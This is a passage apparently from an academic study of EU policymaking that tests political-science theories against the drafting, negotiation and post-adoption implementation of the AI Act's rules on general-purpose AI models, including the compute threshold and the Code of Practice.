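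Decision-making rules increase the effect. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) call the difficulty that these rules add to reaching a decision "institutional friction", and compare the result to an earthquake. Friction holds two of the earth's plates in place while pressure builds up. They slip only when the pressure exceeds the friction, and then they may slip a long way.

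If the pressure for a rule grows by one unit each year, a government without friction makes ten changes of one unit over a decade. A government that cannot agree to act until the pressure reaches ten units makes no change for nine years and then a change of ten units. Real governments deal with thousands of subjects on which pressure builds at different speeds, so in any given year most policies barely change and a few change a great deal.

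This gives the theory a statistical test. If governments responded in proportion to thousands of independent problems, a graph of all the yearly changes would form a bell curve. Friction should produce a taller peak in the middle, made up of many tiny changes, and longer tails, made up of a few huge ones. Kurtosis measures this shape and is higher when the peak and tails are more extreme.

Baumgartner, Breunig and their colleagues measured kurtosis in the United States, Belgium and Denmark at successive stages of policymaking, from the information that reaches government to the final budget. In all three countries it was higher at the later stages, where decisions are harder to make. The countries' results were more similar than different, even though their constitutions have little in common. This counts against any theory in which national institutions explain nearly everything.

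### Budgets under democracy and autocracy

Policies in autocracies could be more punctuated than in democracies, or less. An autocrat needs fewer people's consent, which should allow small, timely adjustments. But he also hears less about problems, because censorship and fear keep people quiet, and he can ignore what he hears until it threatens the regime.

Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, tested these two expectations on four countries whose level of freedom had changed over time. They calculated how much each category of spending changed from year to year, relative to the growth of the whole budget. For Russia, Turkey and Brazil, they grouped the years by rating from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. For Malta, they compared British colonial rule,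 a period of home rule under the British, and recent independence. The table shows L-kurtosis, a version of the measure that is less distorted by a few extreme values. A bell curve has an L-kurtosis of 0.123.

| Country | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 ("not free") | 0.446 ("partly free") |
| Turkey | 0.706 ("partly free") | 0.657 ("free") |
| Brazil | 0.354 ("partly free") | 0.321 ("free") |
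| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (home rule), 0.483 (2001–2011) |

All the budgets were far more punctuated than a bell curve, but less so in each country's freer period. The 2017 team concluded that the advantage of better information outweighs that of faster decisions.

The evidence for this is consistent but thin. The gap in Brazil is only 0.033, and differences between countries are larger than differences between regimes, since "free" Turkey had more punctuated budgets than "not free" Russia. The Brazilian result also reverses when measured by ordinary kurtosis, which is 87 in the less free period and 231 in the freer one. L-kurtosis is the better measure for such data because a few extreme values can drive ordinary kurtosis, but a robust finding would ideally hold on both measures.

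Studies of Hong Kong and mainland China also suggest that information matters. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes*, which covers 73 years of Hungarian history, likewise found mostly stable agendas with occasional large jumps under autocracy. Among democracies, an earlier comparison found British budgets less punctuated than American or Belgian ones. This fits the lower friction of the British system, but the comparison had only seven cases. Jones (2017) expects federalism to make budgets more punctuated because it makes governments less responsive.

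Punctuated equilibrium theory's main weakness is that it explains the pattern of thousands of changes much better than it explains any one of them. It does not predict which policy area will change sharply next, when, or in which direction. Budget changes can be measured in money, but there is no agreed way to decide whether the EU's duties on general-purpose models were ten times as large a change as China's. General-purpose AI also had no long-established policy of its own for a sudden change to interrupt. Some researchers who use the theory doubt that friction and limited attention can explain the very largest budget changes.

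### Whose consent a change needs

George Tsebelis developed veto player theory in the 1990s because he thought political scientists compared systems one feature at a time, such as presidential with parliamentary or two-party with multiparty, and could not explain how these features worked in combination. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) instead compares all systems by who has to agree before existing policy can change.

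Some veto players are institutions that a constitution names, such as a president or a chamber of parliament. Others are parties whose votes a governing coalition needs. Change is harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts veto players by first listing the institutions that must consent. If a stable majority controls one of these institutions, he replaces it with the parties in that majority. He then removes any veto player whose position lies between those of the others, since its consent adds no obstacle.

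By this method, Britain always has one veto player, the governing party. The United States always has three (the House, the Senate and the president), because the majorities in Congress shift from one vote to the next. If American parties were as disciplined as British ones, a party that controlled all three would count as a single veto player. Tsebelis therefore attributes to party discipline much of the effect that people usually attribute to the constitution.

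The Senate's 60-vote threshold makes American policy harder to change than its three veto players (the House, the Senate and the president) alone would make it. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws under one-party control as under divided control. This seems to contradict veto player theory, but Tsebelis replies that the opposition party nearly always has enough senators to block a bill, so control is in effect always divided.

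The EU is one of his best examples. Until the mid-1980s, any national government could in practice block a proposal in the Council. The Single European Act of 1987 opened the way to majority voting, and the EU then adopted hundreds of laws and completed its single market within five years. Tsebelis also counted important labour laws in sixteen European countries and found fewer of them where the veto players were further apart ideologically.

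### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the strictness of a rule on AI models runs from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 0 because there is no rule yet. The European Parliament wants a strictness of 8. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally requires 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If the governments are ordered from most to least keen on strict rules, the pivot is the one whose vote completes that majority. The pivot in this case wants a strictness of 3.

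Each side accepts any rule that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. The pivot's ideal is 3 points away from having no rule, so it accepts anything up to 6, which is equally far from its ideal. Parliament's ideal is 8 points away from having no rule, so it accepts anything on the scale above 0. Both sides prefer 3 to any weaker rule, so the deal should lie between 3 and 6.

Now suppose an election in a large member state moves the pivot to 1. The Council accepts nothing above 2, and the deal lies between 1 and 2. Parliament still wants 8, but it settles for a weak rule because that is better than none.

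The exact result depends on who makes the last offer. With the pivot at 3, the Council would propose 3 if Parliament could only accept or reject the offer, and Parliament would propose something just under 6 if the roles were reversed. In parliamentary systems the government usually has this advantage, since it drafts the bills. In presidential systems the legislature has it, because the president can only sign or veto the bills it passes. An additional veto player at 5 would not change the result, because it would accept every rule that the other two accept.

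The example also shows why laws are hard to amend. If the two sides adopt a rule of 5, that becomes the new status quo. The Council wants to weaken it and Parliament wants to strengthen it, so each would block the other's change. When the EU softens a law soon after adopting it, at least one side has probably changed its position, or the law has turned out differently than they expected.

When a governing party is the only veto player, it can adopt a strictness of 7 if it wants that, or leave things as they are if it wants no rule. The theory allows for change in such a system but does not predict whether it will happen. Tsebelis acknowledges that "veto players per se do not produce any particular political results", and that a prediction also requires the players' preferences and the status quo.

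### Where veto player theory is weak

The theory's main difficulty is that it requires knowing the actors' preferences. If a researcher infers that the pivot stood at 3 because the law came out at 4, the theory has explained nothing. Evidence of preferences has to come from elsewhere, such as position papers or what governments said before the negotiation. The single scale is also a simplification, because real laws cover many questions. Each side can give way on those it cares about less, which leaves more room for a deal than the example suggests.

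Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) criticise work of this kind for covering only the formal decision and ignoring how a subject reached the agenda. Tsebelis's method of counting veto players also leaves out people with informal power, such as an influential minister. He admits that it cannot account for bills that the British House of Lords has killed by delaying them until an election. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* questions the common inference that a country with many veto players is good at keeping its commitments but bad at adapting to new circumstances.

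### Predictions for four kinds of government

The table applies the three theories to the four kinds of system. The theories differ most about the one-party state. Veto player theory suggests quick and easy change there if the leadership is united, while the budget studies suggest long neglect followed by large jumps. For Britain, the advocacy coalition framework suggests that a change of government is the most likely trigger for policy change, punctuated equilibrium theory suggests fairly regular adjustments, and veto player theory is compatible with almost anything.

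| System | Advocacy coalition framework | Punctuated equilibrium theory | Veto player theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplined majority (UK) | Major change is unlikely while the same coalition governs and becomes possible when an election brings in its rivals | Low friction, so fairly frequent adjustments and few huge jumps | One veto player: large change at any time if the governing party wants it, none if it does not |
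| EU | Major change needs broad agreement, so it comes through a shock or a deal between coalitions | High friction, so long quiet periods and then large packages; campaigners move between venues | A law between the positions of Council and Parliament, no stricter than the more reluctant side accepts, and hard to amend |
| One-party state (China) | Outsiders have few openings; coalitions form mainly within the state, and change follows a shock or a shift among the leaders | Little friction but poor information, so long neglect and then large jumps | One veto player if the leadership is united: quick change in any direction |
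| Separated presidential system (US) | Many openings for every coalition; defenders of the status quo need to control only one veto player | High friction in Congress, so long deadlock and rare large laws; activity moves to the states and the executive | Three veto players and a 60-vote Senate: federal laws only with support from both parties, but easy change where the president can act alone |

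## How did general-purpose AI enter the EU AI Act, and which theory fits best?

Few parts of the AI Act changed as much before it passed as the rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no such rules. The Act that governments approved in May 2024 has a chapter on these models, which places some duties on every developer and heavier ones on developers of the most powerful models.

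EU governments had been discussing general-purpose AI in the Council for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 18 November, their ambassadors had agreed on a text that included rules for it. This order of events does not support the usual explanation, which is that ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI into the Act. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard, wrote that the release made clear that the Commission's draft had a significant gap, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, gave much the same account.

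### The gap in the Commission's proposal

The Commission began to write about AI policy in 2018, before large language models were widely known outside the field. In *Narrative dynamics in European Commission AI policy*, af Malmborg (2023) follows its work from the first communication to the 2021 proposal and argues that officials used different kinds of story to make sense of an uncertain technology.

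The University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act* presents a study of the same years by Paul, a political scientist there. She drew on policy documents and interviews with experts who had worked on the subject. Paul argues that sorting AI by risk helped the Commission build a common European market whose products buyers would trust. The scheme was built for finished products, so it had no obvious place for general-purpose models.

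Ronit Justo-Hanani asked in a 2022 article in *Policy Sciences* why the EU had turned to binding rules for digital technology. Wang (2025) summarises the study in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. Justo-Hanani traced the EU's reforms from 2017 onwards, tested three explanations (economic competition, the structure of the EU's institutions, and preferences within Europe), and concluded that all three had contributed. That is plausible, but it does little to show which theory fits best. Her study also predates the main dispute over general-purpose AI, so it cannot explain how the rules on these models came about.

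Within months of the proposal, several lobbying and campaign organisations warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that it did not address AI that cut across its risk categories. One of them was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Uuk (2026), the institute's head of European policy, recalls this in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. He helped to shape the rules and has an interest in showing that the warnings mattered, but the Council's drafts confirm his dates.

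### A year of drafts in the Council

Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the country in the chair, called the presidency, writes the compromise drafts. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each worked on general-purpose AI during their presidencies, before ChatGPT's public release.

| Date | Text | What it required of developers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
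| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nothing specific |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Nothing; anyone who gives the system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties |
| May 2022 | French draft | Several of the high-risk requirements, if customers could put the system to a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council position, completed under the Czech presidency | The same idea, but only after the Commission has adapted the requirements in an implementing act |
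| June 2023 | Parliament position | Legal duties for every "foundation model", whatever its size |
| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | "Mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" |

The Slovenian draft addressed general-purpose AI in a way that favoured its developers. A company that turned another developer's language model into a CV sorter would have carried all the duties for the sorter. The French draft moved some of these duties to the developer. The Czech presidency kept that principle but would have left the Commission to decide later which requirements made sense for general-purpose AI. The Council adopted this position unanimously in December 2022 (*Taxonomy to Regulation*, 2024).

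### Parliament's duties and the two-tier plan

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wrote the duties into the law itself. Developers of foundation models, its term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks, would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of their training data, test their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training.

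Parliament wanted rules for the whole chain of companies from the model's developer to the seller of the final product, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), which draws on an account by Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament. Parliament hoped that a bias in a language model, for instance, could then be found before hundreds of products inherited it.

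Sources disagree about whether this plan already had tiers. Uuk calls it tiered, while Sabbaghian and Singh (2025), in *Strategic Governance and Soft Power*, say it treated all models alike. Both descriptions are fair, because generative models had extra duties but a small company's model had the same basic duties as OpenAI's.

In the trilogue, negotiators discussed dividing models by size or power, and by the meeting of 24 October 2023 they had come close to agreeing on strict duties for only the most powerful ones. Sabbaghian and Singh credit the idea to the Commission and compare it to the EU's two recent laws on online platforms. One of them, the Digital Services Act, already set stricter rules for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Bareis (2023), writing during the talks, instead attributes the tiered plan to Parliament and the Spanish presidency, which then chaired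 the Council.

The disagreement points to a weakness in the evidence. The EU did not publish minutes of these talks. For the crucial weeks, Gstrein and his colleagues rely on news reports by one journalist, Luca Bertuzzi, and so do Sabbaghian and Singh. His reporting was detailed, but the two accounts do not corroborate each other because they share this source.

### The attempt to block the rules

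The near-agreement lasted 17 days. At a meeting on 10 November, representatives of several large member states, including France and Germany, reportedly asked the other negotiators to drop the tiered plan for foundation models. Parliament's officials refused to continue without the plan, and the meeting ended early.

France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper objecting to "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They proposed that developers commit themselves to codes of conduct and publish a standard description of each model. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, which had been the Commission's principle in 2021.

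Mistral, a French developer in business only since April 2023, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, were central to the dispute. Aleph Alpha announced on 6 November that investors had promised it about half a billion dollars. Both companies argued that strict duties would burden European developers more than their American rivals. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had told the French Senate in 2019 that "the transparency of algorithms is a key issue".

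Other groups lobbied on both sides. On 23 November the industry association DIGITALEUROPE published a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which named foundation models as one of two remaining sticking points. It warned that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a 2030 target of 75%. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argued that large technology companies, backed by big member states, were trying to weaken the rules.

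Negotiators had little time, because Parliament would break up for the June 2024 elections and a new Parliament might have reopened the text. The last round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and took about 36 hours. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August.

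### Two tiers and a number

Under the deal, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give the companies that build on them the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence have only the last two duties.

The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed. Providers must also evaluate these models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law leaves the details to a code of practice.

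The negotiators used training computation to decide which models belong in the upper tier. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 300 years for that, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can place a model trained with less computation in the upper tier if it finds the model equally capable.

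The Act gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^25 operations. The idea of a computation threshold came from AI safety specialists and from the United States. In July 2023, researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a paper on regulating "frontier AI", in which they suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. President Biden's executive order of 30 October used the same figure for its reporting duty.

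The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, probably because the negotiators wanted it to catch models that already existed. In December 2023 the Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American threshold would probably have covered neither. The EU's threshold also excluded every European model of the time, which must have made it easier for the French and German governments to accept.

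### Did ChatGPT open the window?

General-purpose AI was on the Council's agenda by November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot have put it there. ChatGPT still looks like what the multiple streams framework calls a focusing event, since it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. But the claim that a new rule follows a datable change fails if ChatGPT is the change.

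The policy-window explanation holds if the window was the Commission's own bill. Once a government proposes a broad law, anyone who sees a gap in it can complain and seek an amendment, so no accident is needed. But a researcher who can choose between two windows after the event is using the freedom that Sabatier objected to. A stricter test would fix the window's date in advance, and the release of ChatGPT fails that test as the origin of the issue.

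ChatGPT's release did make the issue more urgent. Before it, the Council was content to let the Commission settle the details later. Seven months afterwards, Parliament wanted duties in the law itself. Uuk argues that ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore, which fits Kingdon's view that a focusing event usually reinforces an existing worry.

Parliament's language about AI changed much less than the law did. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the stories about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024, including who appeared as heroes and beneficiaries. They found that the stories stayed largely the same through the release of ChatGPT and the adoption of the Act. Parliament continued to express confidence in AI's potential, treat the technology as governable, and call for coordinated regulation. CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, summarises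 the study in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

This is awkward for punctuated equilibrium theory, in which a sharp change of policy usually goes with a change in the subject's public image. It fits the advocacy coalition framework better, because people who already believed that Europe should govern AI did not need new beliefs to include foundation models. The study is weaker evidence against a focusing event, though, because the content of a story does not measure attention. A politician can hold the same general view of AI in 2022 and 2023 and still give foundation models far more of her time.

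ChatGPT increased the demand for rules, but it also set off a rush of investment in companies that build similar models, which helped fund some of the most effective opponents of those rules. The multiple streams framework does not anticipate this second effect. Mistral, for example, raised €105 million in June 2023, the month Parliament voted, when the company was a few weeks old and had no product.

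### Where the provisions came from

The multiple streams framework also predicts that the main provisions will be ready in advance, though Hemesath allows for cases where a government has to improvise. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains both ready-made and improvised provisions.

The principle that developers should carry some of the duties was in the French draft of May 2022, and the summary of training data comes from Parliament's text of June 2023. The tiers have a close precedent in the law on online platforms, which many of the same Commission officials had recently worked on. They were a ready-made solution from a neighbouring field, much like the spillover that Ackrill and Kay found in sugar policy. The threshold came from a discussion among AI safety specialists that had begun only months earlier. The reliance on codes apparently goes back to the paper by the three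 governments that had tried to prevent the rules.

So most of the parts existed before the negotiators needed them, but hardly anyone had spent years getting European officials used to them. If the policy window opened with ChatGPT, the developer's duties were ready but the tiers and the threshold were not. If it opened with the Commission's proposal in 2021, almost nothing was ready. Either way, the process did not look like Kingdon's slow softening up and was closer to the garbage can model he started from.

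### Coalitions in the documents

Advocacy coalitions should be visible before a law passes, and consultation responses are one place to look for them. In his Leiden University master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) analysed position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. He kept 326 of the 440 papers and used fixed rules to pick out sentences that expressed a belief, such as a demand for human oversight. About 9% of sentences qualified. He then grouped the organisations by the themes they emphasised most.

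He found six groups that cut across types of organisation. Campaign groups and other NGOs supplied about 44% of the papers in the group most concerned with rights, but businesses and academic institutions supplied about 15% each. The largest group, which cared mostly about how regulation would work in practice, included companies, universities, public authorities and technical standards bodies. This fits the framework's claim that beliefs hold coalitions together better than job titles do.

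Lake says that his groups are evidence of similar beliefs, not joint action, whereas a coalition in Sabatier's sense must also coordinate. He chose the number of groups in advance, although dividing the papers into five groups gave nearly the same result.

His second finding is that demands about oversight and regulatory design reappeared in the final Act more than broad appeals to values or innovation did. He interprets this as institutional filtering, meaning that EU law-making favours claims that lawyers can turn into enforceable duties. But laws consist mostly of duties and procedures, so an Act will nearly always resemble papers that discuss them. To show filtering, a researcher would need to compare the Act with alternatives lawmakers could have adopted, such as the rejected drafts.

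The papers date from 2020, so they also offer little evidence about alliances over general-purpose models. The governments' behaviour is better evidence. France held the presidency when the Council first proposed requirements for developers, and 18 months later it led the resistance to them. A presidency is expected to act as a neutral broker, so the 2022 draft may not have reflected what the French government wanted. But France, Germany and Italy also voted for the Council position in December 2022, and the same three governments were in office in November 2023, so neither an election nor a new governing coalition can explain their later resistance.

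The arrival of Mistral, a company that duties on general-purpose AI threatened, set off the three governments' change of position, and beliefs add little to the explanation. A defender of the advocacy coalition framework could reasonably reply that the governments' underlying belief never changed, because they may have wanted Europe to have its own AI industry all along. In 2022 the duties would have fallen mainly on American companies, but by late 2023 they would have affected Mistral too. On this reading, the governments changed a secondary belief to protect a more basic one.

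### Small companies or large governments

Wang's thesis is the most direct test of that explanation. He divided the negotiations into three phases and compared company positions, records of lobbying meetings and successive drafts in each. From June to December 2022, lawmakers explored their options and made limited compromises. From December 2022 to June 2023, American companies lobbied intensively, but the text became stricter. From June to December 2023, Mistral and Aleph Alpha became involved, and the text became weaker.

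Wang concludes that the small European companies succeeded where the large American ones had failed because they had privileged access to their own governments, their technical claims seemed more credible, and their talk of European independence in technology matched what many politicians already wanted. This resembles the change of venue that punctuated equilibrium theory describes. Companies that were losing the argument in Parliament took their case to the ministers responsible for industry in Paris and Berlin.

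Sabbaghian and Singh, who also studied the two companies, are more cautious. They see the companies' participation as part of a style of governing in which EU institutions set provisional rules and revise them with the people affected. They do not assume the companies captured the process, but they worry that access to it was unequal.

The sequence in Wang's account is convincing, but the two sets of companies wanted similar things. The late softening may have resulted from their combined lobbying, or from governments' own fear of falling behind the United States, which Mistral conveniently symbolized. The size of the governments' retreat also depends on the baseline. It was sharp compared with Parliament's text or the October plan, but smaller compared with the Council's position of December 2022, which postponed all duties until the Commission had worked them out. Part of the apparent late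 retreat was therefore a refusal to follow Parliament in the first place.

The Act's protection of fundamental rights, a subject in which Mistral had no stake, rose and fell in a similar way. Palmiotto (2025), in *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, traced the choices that strengthened or weakened it at each stage. According to Wang's summary, she concluded that the final version protected these rights less effectively than expected. For example, Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the governments won exceptions for the police in the December talks. Lobbying by two start-ups cannot explain that change. The common factor is that a more ambitious Parliament had to reach agreement with more reluctant governments before the election.

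### How well the veto players explain the deal

Veto player theory predicts a law between the positions of Parliament and the Council, and the December deal fell between them. Both sides' preferences were on record before the deal, in Parliament's vote and the three governments' paper, so they don't have to be inferred from the law. The rules became weaker after large governments' preferences became clearer or changed, as the theory would predict.

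Veto-player theory fits the details less well. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, which is enough to block a qualified majority, but blocking also takes at least four governments, so the three could not formally stop anything alone. They could probably have found a fourth easily, and the Spanish presidency would have been reluctant to outvote the EU's three largest economies anyway. Their influence came partly from their weight and from the Council's habit of seeking consensus, which a count of formal veto players leaves out.

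The deal was also stricter on general-purpose AI than the three governments had asked for. If they had cared only about strictness, they would probably have held out for codes of conduct. They accepted legal duties and fines, probably because the package gave them other things they wanted, such as the exceptions for the police and a threshold above every European model. A theory of bargaining over several subjects at once explains this better than one that considers only strictness. But each subject a researcher adds gives the theory another way to fit the result.

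Each theory explains a different part of what happened. The multiple streams framework best describes how an issue the Commission had overlooked got into a bill already moving through the legislature, and why the bill's rules combined ideas from so many places. Punctuated equilibrium theory rightly emphasizes the move from Parliament to the national capitals, but the stories in Parliament's documents did not change, which counts against it. The advocacy coalition framework is right that general beliefs stayed stable, but it has the most trouble explaining why some governments switched sides without a change in power.

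Veto player theory fits the outcome best because it explains both why the rules survived and why they became weaker. Applying it requires knowing what the players want, however, and the French and German positions hardened only after a new kind of company had appeared in both countries. None of the four theories would have predicted this in 2021.

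## Who decides what the EU rules mean once the law is passed?

The December 2023 deal settled which developers of general-purpose AI the EU would regulate and what kinds of duties they would have, but it left most of the detail for later. Article 55 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable or who should check a company's own tests. *Implementation Documents*, the Future of Life Institute's index, lists 39 further documents the Commission needs to produce, including 8 delegated acts, 9 implementing acts and 9 sets of guidelines.

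Most policy process theories focus on how governments come to adopt laws. If officials, experts and companies settle much of a law's content after it passes, such a theory can correctly explain the law's adoption but leave much of the outcome unexplained.

### Five ways to fill in the law

The Act uses five kinds of instrument to complete its rules on general-purpose AI.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who drafts it | Who can block it, and by when | Position in early December 2026 |
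|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Computation threshold (Article 51(3)), criteria for adding models to the upper tier (52(4)), documentation (53(5) and (6)) | Commission, after consulting national experts | Parliament or the Council, within three months, or six if either extends the period | Apparently none |
| Implementing act | Model evaluations (92(6)), procedure for fines (101(6)), common rules if there is no adequate code (56(9)) | Commission | A committee of member-state officials, before adoption | One, of July 2026, on evaluations and fines |
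| Code of practice | Ways to meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55 (Article 56) | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Nobody, but the Commission can judge it inadequate | In use since August 2025 |
| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of the law (Article 96) | Commission | Nobody, but the EU's Court of Justice can later reject the reading | Published in July 2025 |
| Harmonised standard | Technical ways to comply (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The Commission, which can decline to recognise it | Not yet requested |

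Under Article 97, Parliament can object to a delegated act by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority. A delegated act therefore takes effect unless enough governments oppose it, whereas an ordinary law needs enough of them to support it. Governments representing 60% of the EU's population could not stop a delegated act in the Council, because an objection takes 65%. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Otherwise that power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

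Implementing acts give the member states more control and Parliament less. A committee of national officials votes on the Commission's draft and can normally block it by qualified majority. Parliament can protest that the Commission has exceeded its powers, but it has no veto.

The Commission can issue guidelines without anyone's consent because they are not binding, though they can still matter a great deal. It published its guidelines on general-purpose AI on 18 July 2025, partly in response to companies' complaints about the burden, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The guidelines include two numbers that did not go through Parliament or the Council. The Act does not specify how large a model must be to count as general-purpose, and the guidelines suggest 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. They also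 suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation.

Standards are the slowest of the five. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, a benefit the Code of Practice does not offer. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models by October 2026.

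### Why lawmakers give power away

Lawmakers know less than specialists about a technical subject and cannot foresee how it will develop. In the theory of delegation, they must therefore choose between writing a fixed rule, which will sometimes be wrong, and letting a better-informed official (the "agent") adjust it, though the agent may want something different.

Suppose the result of a rule is the rule plus a shock that nobody can predict, such as a jump in what AI models can do. The legislature wants a result of 0. The shock is equally likely to be +3 or −3, and the legislature's loss is the square of the result's distance from 0. If the legislature fixes the rule at 0, the result is 3 or −3, and the loss is 9 either way.

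An agent who sees the shock before setting the rule can cancel it out, but will aim for its own preferred result. If the agent prefers 2, the result is always 2 and the legislature's loss is 4, so the legislature delegates. If the agent prefers 4, the loss is 16 and the legislature does better with the fixed rule. The legislature is indifferent when the agent's preference is 3 points from its own, the size of the shocks.

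Limiting the agent's power can make delegation better than a fixed rule. Suppose the agent who prefers 4 may never set the rule above 3. When the shock is −3, the agent wants a rule of 7 but can only set 3, so the result is 0 and the legislature loses nothing. When the shock is +3, the agent sets the rule at 1, so the result is 4 and the legislature's loss is 16. The average loss is 8, slightly better than under a fixed rule. This is one reason laws that delegate power usually come with conditions.

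David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed the argument in *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of important US federal laws passed since the Second World War. They found that Congress left the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, and more when the subject was technically complicated.

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured discretion by the length of laws, since a longer text usually leaves officials less room. They compared American states with each other, and parliamentary democracies with each other. Legislators tended to write more detailed laws when they disagreed with the officials who would apply them, had the time and staff to do so, and could not rely on courts or other bodies to correct those officials later. By this measure, the AI Act's 113 articles leave the Commission little discretion, but only six of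 them are about general-purpose models. Negotiators may have kept that chapter short because they trusted the Commission, or because they wrote much of it in the last weeks of the talks and had no time for more.

Fabio Franchino applied the theory to 158 major EU laws in *The Powers of the Union* (2007). He found that governments relied more on the Commission when they voted by qualified majority and the work called for general managerial skills. They relied more on their own national authorities when they had to agree unanimously and the work called for specialised technical knowledge. The AI Act fits his findings only partly. Governments adopted it by qualified majority and put the Commission in charge of general-purpose models, as he would expect, but testing such models is highly specialised work. Governments may have had little choice, because hardly any national authority had the necessary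 staff.

### A threshold that has not moved

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts changing the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It mentions two developments that call for opposite changes. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies can train models above 10^25 operations, so the upper tier may fill up with models that are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so some dangerous models may fall below the threshold. These developments resemble the positive and negative shocks in the example.

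Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and member states had urged it to. Developers were expected to release tens of models above the threshold within months. In February the Commission had put a review of the threshold on an internal list of priorities for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk and the rules on energy reporting to a list of less urgent work, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

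In late November, *Article 51* in the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's online edition of the Act, still gave the training-compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission also does not appear to have formally proposed any other delegated act on general-purpose AI. If it sent a proposal to Parliament and the Council in December, it could not take effect before March 2027 unless both of them waived the waiting period.

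Theories of delegation mostly deal with agents who go too far, and Article 97 guards against that. The problem here is that the Commission may fail to act, which leaves the legislature with the loss from a fixed rule, 9 in the example. Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act but cannot write one, and the phrase "when necessary" lets the Commission judge whether one is needed yet.

The Commission may have a good reason to wait, since a stable threshold helps companies plan. It can also add individual models below the threshold to the upper tier without changing the number. Lawmakers may not have minded much, because they left Article 51 unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026.

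### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice shows much more clearly how the content of the rules can change after adoption. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to "encourage and facilitate" codes that explain how providers can meet their duties. In July 2024 the office invited experts, companies and campaign groups to take part, and nearly a thousand people joined.

The office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance. Participants commented on each draft, and model developers also had separate workshops with the group leaders. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had campaigned for strict rules during the talks on the Act, complained that this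 gave the largest companies privileged access.

The experts published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Article 56 required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July. The drafts differed in several important ways:

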